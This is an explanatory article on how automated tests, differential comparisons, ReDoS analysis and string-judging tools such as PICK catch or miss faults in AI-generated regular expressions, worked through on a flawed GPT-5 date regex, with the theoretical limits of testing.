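# Checking AI-written code that people cannot readily read: what automated tests and analyses catch and miss

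## What the checks are, shown on one generated regex

An automated check is a program that examines another program and reports anything that looks wrong. Programmers have used such checks for decades alongside reading the code, but the balance between the two has shifted since large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, began to write code in volume. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, reports that these models now write a large share of new code and that the standard tests no longer distinguish good code from bad. By September 2026 the leading system had scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. Code that passes can still be unreadable, slow or insecure. On BaxBench, another benchmark that Kadam cites, attacks succeeded against around half of the server programs that otherwise worked correctly.

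When code arrives faster than people can read it, automated checks can replace reading only if they provide what a person who understood the code could. That includes the right verdict on inputs nobody has tried yet, some idea of how long the code can take to run, and a warning when the request itself was muddled.

Regular expressions and parsers are good tests of the idea because people rely on them heavily and read them badly. A regular expression, or regex, is a short pattern that defines which strings of text match. In the notation that Python's *Regular expression operations* describes, most characters stand for themselves, `[0-5]` stands for any one character in that range, `\d` for a digit, and `{4}` for exactly four copies of whatever precedes it. A star means any number of copies, including none. A vertical bar separates alternatives, and `(?:` opens a group that `)` closes. The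 anchors `^` and `$` tie the pattern to the start and end of the text.

A parser is a program that reads text or bytes in some format and either builds a structure from them or rejects them. A browser uses one to read web pages, and a calendar program uses one to turn typed characters into a day, a month and a year.

A regex packs each decision into a character or two, with no names or intermediate steps. To vouch for one, a reader has to picture all the strings it accepts, and also the strings just outside that set. Parsers are longer and do have names in them, but what a parser does with malformed input can depend on a path through many functions, and there are far more malformed inputs than anyone will think of. *Is Reuse All You Need?* (Çakar, Burmane and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers struggling to balance patterns that are too liberal, and accept bad data, against patterns that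 are too conservative, and refuse good data. It also reports that where no formal standard exists, the regex can become the de facto specification. The reader then has no separate statement of what the code is meant to do to check the pattern against.

### A date pattern from GPT-5

This section's example comes from *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues. On 15 September 2025, they asked ChatGPT, then running OpenAI's GPT-5, for a regex that checks whether a dd-mm-yyyy string is a valid date. The first answer included a warning that the regex checked only the structure. The regex also put the month first, so it accepts 01-31-2023 and rejects 31-01-2023. They then asked for a regex that checks for real dates, and ChatGPT produced a second one, about 200 characters long once its lines are joined.

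Prasad and colleagues judge that a developer is unlikely to be able to inspect this for correctness, and they built a tool, PICK, that has people judge example strings instead. With some patience, though, the pattern does come apart. After the opening `^`, one outer group holds four branches, each in brackets of its own, with vertical bars between them. The apparent plan behind the branches is sound:

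- day 31, in the seven months that have one, written `31-(?:0[13578]|1[02])-` and then a four-digit year, `(?:\d{4})`;
- days 29 and 30, in every month except February, written `29|30-(?:0[13-9]|1[0-2])-` and then the same year part;
- 29 February, in leap years, written `29-02-` and then a year that fits either `\d\d(?:0[48]|[2468][048]|[13579][26])` or `[048]000`;
- days 01 to 28, in any month, written `0[1-9]|1\d|2[0-8]-` for the day, then `(?:0[1-9]|1[0-2])-` for the month and the same year part.

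Those four cases cover the calendar exactly, but the second and fourth are written incorrectly. The second begins with `29|30-`, followed by the month and the year. MDN's *Disjunction*, a reference page for web developers, explains that the vertical bar has the lowest precedence of any regex operator, so a larger pattern must group any alternatives it contains. This branch doesn't group them, so the bar splits the entire branch in two, and it matches either "29" alone or "30-" followed by a month and a year. The intended form was `(?:29|30)-`. Because of the same mistake, the fourth branch matches "01" to "09" alone, "10" to "19" alone, or a complete date whose day is between 20 and 28.

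The pattern has two more faults. It has no `$` at the end, although the first answer did, and its leap-year branch mishandles century years. A century year is a leap year if it is divisible by 400, as 2000 is, but `[048]000` matches only 0000, 4000 and 8000.

Which strings the regex accepts depends on how the surrounding program calls it. Python's `fullmatch` function requires the whole string to match, while `match` requires a match only at the beginning.

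If the whole string must match, the bare two-character alternatives cannot match a full date. The regex then accepts 126 of the 365 dates in 2023: 7 on day 31, 11 on day 30, and 9 × 12 = 108 on days 20 to 28. It rejects the other 239, which are the first nineteen days of every month (228 dates) and the 29th of the eleven months other than February. It also rejects 29-02-2000, because of the century slip. It accepts "07", one of the twenty two-character strings that the stray alternatives let in.

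If the regex only has to match the beginning of a string, it accepts any string that starts with 01 to 19 or with 29, whatever follows. It also accepts complete dates with the days 20 to 28, 30 and 31, so every real date passes. But so do "01 bananas" and 29-02-2023, even though 2023 was not a leap year. The leap-year branch has no effect in this mode, because the engine tries alternatives from left to right and a string that starts with 29 matches an earlier one.

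The second mode is harder for a developer to catch with a handful of tests. The regex correctly accepts today's date and the last leap day. It also correctly rejects some well-chosen invalid dates, such as 31-04-2023 and 30-02-2024, because the alternatives for days 30 and 31 are intact. To find the fault, the developer has to think of testing 29-02-2023, or a thirteenth month with a low day number, such as 10-13-2023.

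### Inputs, and something that knows the right answer

A check that runs code consists of a source of inputs and an oracle, which is whatever decides whether the program's output on a given input is right. In a handwritten test, a person supplies both. Computers can produce millions of inputs, so the oracle tends to be the harder part. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, compare real oracles with a hypothetical one, the ground truth, that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it passes is correct, and complete if it passes everything that is correct. Real oracles cannot in general be both. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* names the two resulting errors: a miss, where a wrong program passes, and a false alarm, where a correct program fails. Barr and colleagues observe that when no automatic oracle is good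 enough, a person is the final source of the answer.

Property-based testing gets around part of this by asking for less than the full answer. A property is a statement that must hold for every valid input. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the goal as

$$\forall x \in X:\ pre(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x))$$

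Here $f$ is the program, $X$ the set of possible inputs, $pre$ the condition that makes an input valid, and $P$ the property. Since $X$ is usually too large to test in full, a generator draws a sample of inputs and the test checks $P$ on each. An input that breaks the property is a counterexample. Hypothesis, the Python library that Naziri and colleagues use, draws 100 inputs by default and shrinks a failing input to a smaller one that still fails.

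A sensible property for the date regex is "every real date is accepted, in full". The generator picks days from the calendar and prints them as dd-mm-yyyy. The oracle is simple because every input is a real date, so the right answer is always yes. If the program uses `fullmatch`, about two in three generated dates fail, and the test exposes the fault almost at once. If the program uses `match`, a test that records only whether the regex matched will pass on every date. To catch the fault, the test must also check that the match covers the whole date. For 15-06-2023, the engine matches only "15".

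Even the stricter version checks only that the regex accepts dates, so a pattern that accepted any text would pass. Naziri and colleagues give the classic example of this problem: a sorting program that drops half the elements still passes a test that checks only whether its output is in order. To catch such errors, the developer needs a second property, that the regex rejects everything else, as well as a generator that produces plausible non-dates and some way of knowing that they are not dates.

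Sampling can also miss rare errors. Suppose the developer adds the missing brackets and the `$`. The century slip remains and affects 22 leap days out of the 3,652,059 dates between the years 1 and 9999. If the generator drew every date with equal probability, about one in 1,700 runs of 100 dates would include one of those days. A generator that favoured the ends of months and century years would catch the slip far more often, but whoever wrote it would have to think of century years.

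### Comparing with a date library

Differential testing runs two programs meant to behave alike on the same inputs and compares their outputs. The tester treats the output of one, the reference program, as correct. Python's built-in date type is an obvious reference for dates. According to Python's *datetime date*, it accepts a day only if the given month of the given year has that day, and otherwise raises an error. Unlike the property, this reference gives an answer for invalid dates as well as valid ones.

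The shape dd-mm-yyyy contains eight digits, so there are 10<sup>8</sup>, or 100 million, digit strings of that shape. A computer can try them all, and sampling luck drops out of the matter. Working the totals out by hand from the branches gives this:

| Over all 100 million strings | As generated, whole string must match | As generated, matching beginning is enough | With brackets and `$` added |
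| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strings the regex accepts | 1,262,403 | 21,260,000 | 3,652,403 |
| Real dates it refuses | 2,389,783 | 0 | 22 |
| Strings it accepts and the library refuses | 127 | 17,607,941 | 366 |

The last column shows that the method always finds the 22 leap days that random sampling would almost certainly miss.

The 366 may not be errors. They are the days of the year 0000. Python's date type starts at year 1, so the library rejects all of them, while the repaired regex treats 0000 as a leap year. (The 127 in the first column are also strings for the year 0000.) Nobody told GPT-5 whether the year 0000 should count. The failing test doesn't show whether these disagreements are bugs in the regex or false alarms caused by a limit of the library, so a person has to decide.

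The test of all 100 million strings also covers only strings with the right shape, so it leaves out "07" and "01 bananas". It omits dates in other scripts too. In Python, `\d` matches any Unicode decimal digit, so the regex accepts a year typed in Eastern Arabic numerals. The test would also miss a problem with `$`, which matches just before a final line break as well as at the very end. As a result, the repaired pattern, called through `match`, accepts a date followed by a line break. Whether these omissions matter depends on what the rest of the program does with the string.

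### The check that finds nothing

Regex-safety analysis checks whether a pattern could take too long to match. Many languages use a backtracking engine, a matcher that tries one alternative and goes back to try another if it fails. On certain patterns, the number of routes it must try can grow much faster than the input, so an attacker can send a string that ties up a server. This is called regular expression denial of service, or ReDoS. *SoK* (Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues, 2024) recounts how slow matches caused outages at Stack Overflow in 2016 and Cloudflare in 2019, though neither involved an attacker. It lists three requirements for an attack: a backtracking engine, a vulnerable regex, and input that the attacker controls.

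Some analysis tools read the regex and look for dangerous constructions. Others run it on generated strings and look for strings that it processes slowly, and hybrids do both. *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools* (Mahassadi, Khoury and colleagues, 2026) notes that tools that read the regex are prone to false alarms and that tools that run it may miss vulnerable regexes.

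Neither approach has anything to find in the date regex. *Improving Developers' Understanding of Regex Denial of Service Tools* (Hassan, Aamir and colleagues, 2022) shows that a vulnerable regex must contain a region with infinite ambiguity, where the number of ways to match a string grows without limit as the string gets longer. In its example, `(a|a)*`, each letter can be matched in two ways, so a run of $N$ letters can be matched in $2^N$ ways. That growth requires unbounded repetition, and the date regex has no `*` or `+`, only `{4}`. It can never match more than ten characters, and an input of a million characters gives it no extra work. The clean result is correct, but the regex still refuses 239 days of 2023.

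Sonar's *RSPEC 5850*, a rule for automatic code checkers, covers alternatives mixed with the anchors `^` and `$`, a precedence mistake closely related to the missing brackets in the date regex. In that regex an outer group separates the anchor from the alternatives, so the rule wouldn't apply. A human reader who knows one form of the mistake will often recognise the other, but a rule that matches a fixed construction won't.

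### Wrong, slow, or not what anyone wanted

So one pattern can fail a property, disagree with a library millions of times and pass a safety analysis without contradiction, because each check tests something different. The property concerns real dates, the comparison concerns digit strings of one shape, and the safety analysis concerns running time on hostile input. The standard list of software weaknesses also separates wrong behaviour from slow behaviour. Çakar and colleagues point to its entries CWE-20 (improper input validation), for a regex that lets the wrong strings through, and CWE-1333 (inefficient regular expression complexity), for one that takes too long. A developer who hears that a generated regex "passed its checks" learns very little without knowing what those checks tested.

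Wrong specifications are harder to catch than either. Suppose the program's users write the month first. A correct dd-mm-yyyy regex would then read 03-04-2023 as 3 April when the user meant 4 March, and every check above would pass, because the property, the library test and the regex are all based on the same wrong format. The reference program also has built-in assumptions. Python's date type applies the present-day Gregorian calendar to earlier centuries, so it rejects 29-02-1500, which was a valid date in the Julian calendar that Europe used at the time. This rule suits a booking system, but it would reject some correct dates in a catalogue of medieval charters.

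Prasad and colleagues take this further with a request for a regex that recognises the countries of North America. They argue that even a perfect language model could not settle whether to include the Caribbean, because the question has no canonical answer. A differential test could not settle it either, because the result would only reflect the opinion of whoever wrote the reference list.

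## How well people read regexes and judge what they do

Working out what the date regex accepts required reading every branch carefully. Few developers do that, so automated checks should be compared with how accurately developers ordinarily read a regex and how they test one they would rather not read.

### Reading patterns of a few characters

For *Exploring Regular Expression Comprehension* (2017), Chapman, Wang and Stolee recruited 180 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They admitted only those who answered at least four of five basic regex questions correctly. Each participant saw ten regexes and decided which of five strings each regex matched. About 30 people judged each of the study's 60 regexes.

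Average accuracy ranged from 54% to 95%, where guessing would score about 50%. Participants scored 94% on `tri[a-f]3` but only 58% on `[^0-9]`, where the caret means "any character except these". They possibly did worse on the second because a string counted as a match if any part of it fitted the pattern. `[^0-9]` therefore matches "98x", which a reader who takes the pattern to mean "no digits" would reject.

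How a pattern was written also affected the scores. A regex for a curly bracket scored 79% when it contained the brackets themselves and 54% when it contained their numeric codes. But small differences may be noise. Shape of Code's *An experiment involving matching regular expressions* (2020), a blog post that reanalyses the data, points out that `no[w-z]5` scored six percentage points higher than `no[wxyz]5`, while a nearly identical pair, `tri[a-f]3` and `tri[abcdef]3`, differed by less than one.

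All of these regexes were under 30 characters long, while the date regex was about 200. Even with patterns this short, a reader who judges 90% of strings correctly has about a 65% chance of misjudging at least one of ten strings, if the mistakes are independent.

### How developers choose and test regexes

For *Regexes are Hard* (2019), Michael, Donohue and colleagues surveyed 279 professional developers and interviewed 17 of them. The sample was not random, because 121 of the developers surveyed worked at one large media company and the rest came through the researchers' contacts and online message boards. The survey predates AI coding assistants, and the developers were describing regexes that people had written or copied.

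Respondents valued regexes but did not enjoy reading them. At the media company, 88% called regexes valuable in their job, and 70% of respondents disagreed that regexes are more readable than other code. When several existing regexes would work, interviewees preferred the shortest one or the one with the fewest special characters. Many liked to reuse a pattern from a source they trusted, such as a popular Stack Overflow answer, and some then tested it less. A regex newly written by a language model has no history of use to support that trust.

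Developers' confidence in a regex depended largely on how much sample data they had. One tested against all the available production data but conceded that such input could never be "universal". Several found edge cases hard to imagine, and some tested less when only colleagues would use the results. One used property-based tests to generate extra inputs. Nobody mentioned the research tools that generate test strings from a regex.

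Sample data helped least with risks that developers did not know about. Only 38% knew what ReDoS was. Many interviewees worried about speed only after they noticed a delay, but ordinary data may never contain the kind of string that causes one. Programming languages differ in the syntax they allow and in what the same syntax matches, but some interviewees believed that a regex behaves the same way in every language.

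Projects test their regexes less than these interviews might suggest. Wang and Stolee (2018), in *How Well Are Regular Expressions Tested in the Wild?*, ran the tests of 1,225 Java projects and recorded the strings that reached each regex. They looked only at calls to functions that require the whole string to match. The projects' code contained 18,426 such calls, and the tests reached 17% of them.

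The tests exercised 15,096 regexes, but the median regex was tested on only two different strings, and 42% on just one. For 73% of the tested regexes, the strings either all matched or all failed. Typical projects may test regexes less thoroughly, since Wang and Stolee chose only projects that had tests.

In one of their examples, a plugin for Maven, a tool that builds Java programs, contained the regex `\d+\.d+`. Its author presumably meant digits, a dot and more digits, but left out a backslash, so the last part matches only the letter d. The regex matches "1.d" but not "1.5". Testing it on any ordinary decimal number would have exposed the mistake.

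Software such as Rex can supply more strings that a given regex will match. To test Rex, Wang and Stolee represented each regex as a network of states that the matcher moves through, and measured how many of those states a set of strings visited. With equal numbers of matching strings, Rex's strings visited an average of 69% of the states and the developers' tests visited 70%. But Rex can't check whether those matches are what the developer intended. For `\d+\.d+` it would produce strings such as "1.d", and somebody would still have to notice that the regex shouldn't match them, though that is much easier than spotting the missing backslash.

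### Warnings that developers cannot interpret

Developers who do not know about ReDoS need a tool to warn them, but the warning has limited use if they cannot understand it. Hassan and colleagues identified 120 developers whose open-source projects contained a regex that detection tools flagged as vulnerable, and nine of them agreed to take part in a study.

After training in how the tools work, each developer saw a detection tool's output for their own regex and rated how well they understood what made it vulnerable. The median answer was "very weakly". A second tool then produced a repaired regex that accepted the same strings as the original. The median rating for understanding why the repair was safe was also "very weakly", and one developer said the output "does not make a whole lot of sense to me".

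The researchers then added short descriptions of common faulty patterns. One describes two adjacent repeated parts that can match the same text, as in `\w*\d*`. Because `\w` also matches digits, the engine can divide a run of digits between the two parts at any point. With these descriptions, the median rating for understanding the flaw rose to "strongly". With a list of repair strategies as well, the rating for understanding the fix rose to "very strongly". Eight of the nine were more comfortable putting the resulting fix into their own code than the tool's version.

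These large changes were in how well the developers felt they understood. Nobody tested whether they could now predict which regexes were slow. The descriptions also always came after the developers had spent time on the problem.

A repair that is easy to understand can also change which strings the regex accepts, so a developer who understands why the new regex is fast still needs to check that it is correct. One of the suggested repairs turns `\w*\d*` into `[a-zA-Z_]*\d*`, which no longer accepts "a1b". Keeping only `\w*` would have removed the ambiguity without changing the accepted strings. Hassan and colleagues examined 54 repairs that developers had made in real projects and found that 51 changed the regex's behaviour.

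In another experiment, the team taught 20 developers with novice or intermediate regex skills to apply two sets of rules, one new and one older, by hand to short regexes they had just composed. The developers correctly judged whether a regex was ambiguous in the dangerous way every time with the new rules and half the time with the older ones. The comparison favors the new rules because the researchers designed three of the five tasks around known weaknesses of the older ones. They also told participants to follow the rules whether or not they believed them. Still, the result suggests that people can apply an accurate rule to a short regex after learning it.

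### Judging strings instead of patterns

Prasad and colleagues' tool, PICK, relies on people being better at judging strings than regexes. The user describes the regex in words. PICK gets about four candidate regexes from one or more language models, then shows the user strings that some candidates match and others don't. The user accepts each string, rejects it, or marks it as unsure.

To find those strings, PICK treats each regex as the set of strings it matches. If $L(A)$ and $L(B)$ are the sets for candidates $A$ and $B$, the disagreements are

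$$\big(L(A) \setminus L(B)\big) \cup \big(L(B) \setminus L(A)\big),$$

that is, everything that one candidate matches and the other does not. Software can compute this set exactly for ordinary regexes and draw examples from it. If the set is empty, the two candidates are equivalent, and PICK groups them together. Otherwise each example separates at least two candidates, and the user does not have to think of the edge cases that developers in the survey found so hard to imagine.

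Every verdict counts as a vote on all the candidates:

- If the user accepts a string, each candidate that matches it gets an upvote and each candidate that doesn't gets a downvote.
- If the user rejects a string, each candidate that matches it gets a downvote. The others get nothing, so a candidate cannot win merely because the user disliked its rivals.
- Two downvotes eliminate a candidate. A candidate needs at least one upvote to win.

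Prasad and colleagues first eliminated a candidate after a single downvote, but many people in their pilot studies then eliminated every candidate. Raising the limit to two downvotes made this noticeably less common. PICK lowers the limit when two candidates differ on too few strings. For example, `a*` and `a+` differ only on the empty string, because `a+` requires at least one `a`.

The paper includes a run for "Unix filepaths", the addresses of files on Unix-like systems, with four candidates called R1 to R4:

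| String shown | User's verdict | Candidates that match it | Total downvotes for R1, R2, R3, R4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `/a/a` | accept | R1, R4 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| `../a/` | accept | R2, R4 | 1, 1, 2, 0 |
| `/a` | accept | R1, R4 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| `//` | reject | R1 | 2, 2, 3, 0 |

R3 drops out after the second string, R2 after the third and R1 after the fourth. That leaves R4, with three upvotes and no downvotes. PICK keeps counting votes for eliminated candidates because the user can change an earlier verdict, which may bring one of them back.

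The last verdict is debatable because `//` is a valid path to the root directory on Linux. A user who knew this would have accepted it, which would have given R4 its first downvote and kept R1 as a candidate. The user never had to read a regex, but the result still depended on what they knew about file paths.

### Does it work better than choosing from a list?

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on regexes, access-control policies and temporal-logic formulas. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and screened them for programming experience. A candidate needed four upvotes to win in the studies, instead of the usual one.

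The regex and policy studies each had three groups of 50 people. One group simply chose from the list of candidates, with the options of answering "none" or "unsure". The second used PICK with the candidates visible, and the third used PICK with them hidden. These are the percentages who got each problem right:

| Problem | Chose from the list | PICK, candidates visible | PICK, candidates hidden |
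| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regex: words with "b" in every even position | 22 | 60 | 72 |
| Regex: 24-hour times | 62 | 66 | 84 |
| Regex: valid dates (no correct candidate) | 26 | 70 | 66 |
| Regex: variable names | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| Policy: financial documents | 40 | 66 | 70 |
| Policy: grading | 46 | 68 | 66 |
| Policy: network equipment | 46 | 60 | 64 |

PICK users did better than the list group on every problem, but not always by a statistically significant margin. Both PICK groups did significantly better on the even-position words, the dates and the financial policy. Only the group with hidden candidates did significantly better on the times, and only the group with visible candidates did on the grading policy. The differences on variable names and network equipment could be due to chance.

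The mistakes in the list group show how a wrong regex can look right. In the first problem, words had to use only the letters a and b, have at least two letters, and have a "b" in every even position. Nineteen people chose `((a|b)b)+`, which puts a "b" in every even position but matches only words of even length, so it rejects "aba". Only 11 chose the correct regex, which had an optional extra letter at the end.

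On the date problem, 19 people in the list group chose a regex that mixes up the month lengths, so it accepts 31 April and rejects 31 January. None of the 13 people in the list group who said they regularly used or wrote regexes got both this problem and the even-position problem right.

The date scores for PICK should be read with caution. No candidate was correct, so participants passed by eliminating all four, which they could also do by carelessly misjudging a few strings. In the policy study, which always included a correct candidate, participants in each PICK group were two to four times as likely as those in the list group to eliminate every candidate. Prasad and colleagues had not planned that comparison and did not test its significance. If that difference holds up, PICK changes the kind of mistake people make as well as the number. Users know something went wrong when they end up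 with no regex, but they may not discover for months that a plausible one they picked is wrong.

Access-control policies state who may do what with which resource. In the grading problem, they govern which faculty, students and teaching assistants may view or grade an assignment. One person can be both a student and a teaching assistant, and people reading the rules can easily miss such overlaps. PICK showed participants individual requests, and they decided whether the described policy should allow each one. Requests stay the same size as the policy grows, which matters because real policies can cover hundreds of roles. The policies in the study were deliberately short to give the list group a reasonable chance.

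### Novices and temporal logic

Temporal logic describes how things change over time, and engineers use it to specify the behaviour of robots and other systems. The study presented it as an instrument panel with coloured lights. One task was to find the formula for "red is on in exactly one state". A wrong candidate meant "at some point red is on, and afterwards it never is", which also allows red to be on for two states before it goes off for good. A participant could spot the error from that sequence of lights without being able to read the formula.

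Prasad and colleagues did not assume that the 50 participants knew temporal logic, and they hid the formulas in PICK. They took the candidate formulas from two earlier studies, in which people trained in the logic had written formulas for the same descriptions. Over three problems, the novices found the correct formula 56% of the time. The trained people had written a correct one 43% of the time in one study and 44% in the other. Most of the novices' advantage came from the "exactly one state" problem, and the difference was not significant on either of the other two.

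The study shows that people can often select the right formula by its behaviour with modest effort. The participants who succeeded needed a median of 8, 16 and 14 verdicts with three, seven and nine candidates, respectively. The study does not show that a novice with PICK understands temporal logic as well as a specialist. The novices' task was easier in one respect, because they had to recognise a correct formula among the candidates, while the trained people had to write one.

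It is unclear whether seeing the candidates also helps. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the visible and hidden groups on any problem, though with groups of 50, a moderate effect could easily go undetected. In the regex study, 44 of 50 people in each PICK group thought that seeing the candidates was, or would be, useful. A different kind of visibility helped in *Interpretable Program Synthesis* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), where 18 participants solved three regex tasks more successfully when a tool that builds regexes from examples showed them what it was trying.

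### Right answers that lead to a wrong regex

PICK improved people's scores, but 16% to 42% of participants who used it still got a given regex problem wrong. The participants were crowd workers with no stake in the result, and a developer who has to use the regex might take more care. Even a user who judges every string correctly can end up with a wrong regex.

The study's date problem, which asked for valid dates in mm/dd/yyyy form, shows how this could happen. These were the four candidates:

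- the first accepts only two-digit years;
- the second refuses the 31st of every month, and 29 February;
- the third has the month lengths the wrong way round, and also refuses 29 February;
- the fourth accepts any digits in the right places.

Suppose the user accepts 01/05/2024 and 03/07/2024, which eliminates the first candidate, then rejects 45/67/2024 and 88/12/2024, which eliminates the fourth. The second and third now differ only on the 31st of April, June, September and November. The user correctly rejects two of those dates, which eliminates the third. The second has two upvotes and no downvotes, so it wins under PICK's normal rules, even though it does not match 31 December.

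This user was unlucky, since 12/31/2024 would have counted against the first three candidates if it had appeared early. But once only the second and third remain, no string on which they disagree can reveal that both reject 29 February. The same would be true of any mistake that all the candidates share, which is a real possibility when the same language model wrote them. PICK lets users add their own strings and can include examples suggested by the model, but this helps only if the person or the model thinks of the right one.

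PICK also doesn't protect against slow regexes. `\w*\d*` and `\w*` match exactly the same strings, so the tool puts them in the same group and keeps both for the user to choose between. The ReDoS study suggests that most users would need help to see why one of them is dangerous.

The method also requires a language in which software can compute differences, and examples that people can judge at a glance. Most regexes meet the first condition. Wang and Stolee converted 96% of 13,597 regexes from Python projects into the kind of state network that such comparisons use. Many of the rest contained backreferences, which require the text to repeat something it matched earlier. Database queries are harder because software cannot always decide whether two queries are equivalent, and a person can judge a query's result only by checking it against the data. A parser written in an ordinary programming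 language does not meet the first condition, because no algorithm can find the differences between every pair of programs.

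## What a passed check can establish in theory

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave the same. Much else about automated checks can also be proved mathematically, without experiments, including how much evidence a run of passed tests provides and why a six-character regex can stall a server.

### A hundred passes

Suppose a program breaks a property on a fraction $p$ of the inputs that a generator draws. A single draw passes with probability $1-p$, so $N$ independent draws all pass with probability

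$$(1-p)^N.$$

If $p$ is large, a long run of passes would be surprising. The usual convention is to rule out every value of $p$ that would have given the run less than a 5% chance. Setting $(1-p)^N = 0.05$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written for surgeons, traces it to a 1983 paper by a Canadian statistician, Hanley, on what to conclude when no patient in a series has come to harm.

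Hypothesis' *Configuring test settings* gives a default of 100 examples, which would bound $p$ at just under 3%. If a program failed on more than that share of draws, a run of 100 would catch it at least 95% of the time. The chance that a passing program is correct also depends on how often programs of its kind are wrong to begin with, so it is not necessarily 95%.

A 3% failure rate would be far too high for most software. A service that handles a million requests a day could fail 30,000 of them and still be within the bound, and lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million passes. According to its documentation, the Hypothesis library may miss uncommon bugs at the default setting, and its developers have seen it find new bugs in SymPy, a Python algebra library, after several million examples.

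The bound also applies only to the distribution that the generator samples. For example, the repaired date regex still contains the century slip. If the generator draws uniformly from all real dates, $p$ is about six in a million, and a tester would need half a million draws for a 95% chance of exposing the slip. If the generator draws only 29 February in years divisible by 400, there are 24 such dates and the regex rejects 22 of them, so $p$ is 92%. Because the failure rate depends on both the program and the generator, a rate measured with one generator does not show how often users will run into the fault unless their inputs follow the same distribution.

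According to Hypothesis' *Domain and distribution*, the tool's inputs are deliberately neither uniform nor realistic, because the aim is to find a failure in as few runs as possible. It favours the ends of number ranges, alters and replays earlier examples, and uses interesting-looking constants from the source code. These methods probably make 100 examples more useful for finding bugs, but they also stop the draws from being independent, so the 3% figure does not strictly apply. A developer who wants to state a failure rate needs a simpler generator that draws inputs independently.

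The calculation also assumes that nobody changed the program in response to these inputs. If someone repairs a program until it passes a fixed set of 100 examples, the result shows only that it passes those 100.

Sampling becomes conclusive once it has covered every possible input. If a test takes an integer from 0 to 19, Hypothesis usually detects after 20 runs that it has tried every value, and stops. If the program is deterministic, those 20 passes prove that the property holds for every integer in that range.

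### Inputs that somebody chooses

Now suppose that a program misbehaves on exactly one string of eight lowercase letters. There are $26^8$ such strings, about 209 billion, so a million random ones will include the bad one with probability

$$\frac{10^6}{26^8} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{-6},$$

or about five in a million. The tester would almost certainly see a million passes and could correctly conclude that the program fails on fewer than three random strings in a million. But an attacker who knows the string can make the program fail every time. Random tests say little about security for this reason, and little about any fault that depends on one particular value.

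Fuzzing, which runs a program on a very large number of automatically generated inputs, has the same problem on a larger scale. *STADS* (2018) adapts a method from ecology, where researchers use the species they have seen to estimate how many they have not. It counts the distinct paths that inputs take through the program's code instead of species, and estimates the probability that the next input will take a new one. In one run, this estimate had fallen to about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours.

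*STADS* treats that number as an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a new vulnerability. This assumes that a new vulnerability always comes with a new path. That assumption can fail, because a division that crashes only when the divisor is zero can lie on a path the fuzzer has already taken thousands of times. The estimate also applies only to the next input from this fuzzer, and an attacker has no reason to use the same fuzzer.

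### Rice's theorem

A checker that analyzed the code itself could cover all inputs at once. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what such a checker can do. If a statement about what a program computes is true of some programs and false of others, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the statement is true of it.

Suppose there were a perfect checker for the statement "this program parses dates correctly". For any program $M$, we could write a new program that first runs $M$, ignores its output, and then parses a date using code known to be correct. The new program is a correct date parser if $M$ eventually stops, but it never reaches the date if $M$ runs forever. The checker's verdict would therefore reveal whether $M$ stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every $M$, so no such checker can exist.

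The theorem rules out only a checker that handles every program, always answers and is always right. A tool that drops one of these requirements can still be very useful. It may prove that one particular parser is correct, sometimes report "don't know", or raise some false alarms. It can also handle only programs in a language too simple to contain an arbitrary $M$, such as the original form of regular expressions.

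### Comparing two regexes exactly

Classical regexes use only ordinary characters, sequence, alternatives and repetition. Notation such as `[a-z]`, `+` and `{4}` abbreviates combinations of these. Software can turn any classical regex into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the text one character at a time, updating its state after each. It accepts the text if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. Exact comparison is possible because the current state is the machine's only memory.

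One wrong answer to the PICK study's even-position problem was `((a|b)b)+`. A correct one is `((a|b)b)+(a|b)?`, where the question mark makes the last letter optional. To compare the two, software feeds the same letters to both automata and watches for a disagreement:

| Text so far | `((a\|b)b)+` | `((a\|b)b)+(a\|b)?` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | rejects | rejects |
| a | rejects | rejects |
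| ab | accepts | accepts |
| aba | rejects | accepts |

In practice, the software builds a product automaton, in which each state pairs one state from each machine. From the starting pair, it follows every possible first letter, then every possible second letter, and so on, until it reaches a pair in which exactly one machine accepts. The letters along that route form a string that one regex matches and the other doesn't. Because the search tries shorter routes first, no shorter string distinguishes the regexes.

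These automata have four and five states, including a dead state in each for strings that can no longer be accepted. There are therefore at most 20 pairs of states, and the search can reach only five of them. In general, if the machines have $r$ and $s$ states and differ on any string, they differ on one with fewer than $rs$ characters. So a complete search is finite, and if it finds no disagreement, it proves the machines equivalent on all of the infinitely many possible strings. The same search can check containment by looking only for pairs in which the first machine accepts and the second rejects. It finds none here, so the correct regex accepts everything that the faulty one does.

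This is much stronger than running tests. A list of all the dates that the Python library accepts is a classical regex, though a very long one. Comparing the repaired date pattern with that list would find every disagreement, including the years in Eastern Arabic numerals that the test of 100 million digit strings left out.

An exact check can require a very large automaton. The automaton built directly from a regex may have several possible next states for the same letter. *On Practical Regular Expressions* (2014) describes the standard remedy, the power-set construction, which builds a new machine whose states each stand for a set of the old machine's states. If the old machine has $n$ states, the new one can have as many as $2^n$. For example, the 16-character regex `(a|b)*a(a|b){19}` matches strings of a's and b's that have an "a" in the twentieth place from the end. A machine with only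 one next state for each letter has to track the last 20 letters to check that, which takes over a million states.

*On the Structure and Complexity of Rational Sets of Regular Languages* (2013) states that even deciding whether a regex accepts every string is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can decide this using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the regex, but the problem is as hard as any other that can be solved within such a memory limit, and nobody expects a method that is fast on all regexes. Short everyday patterns seldom come near the worst case.

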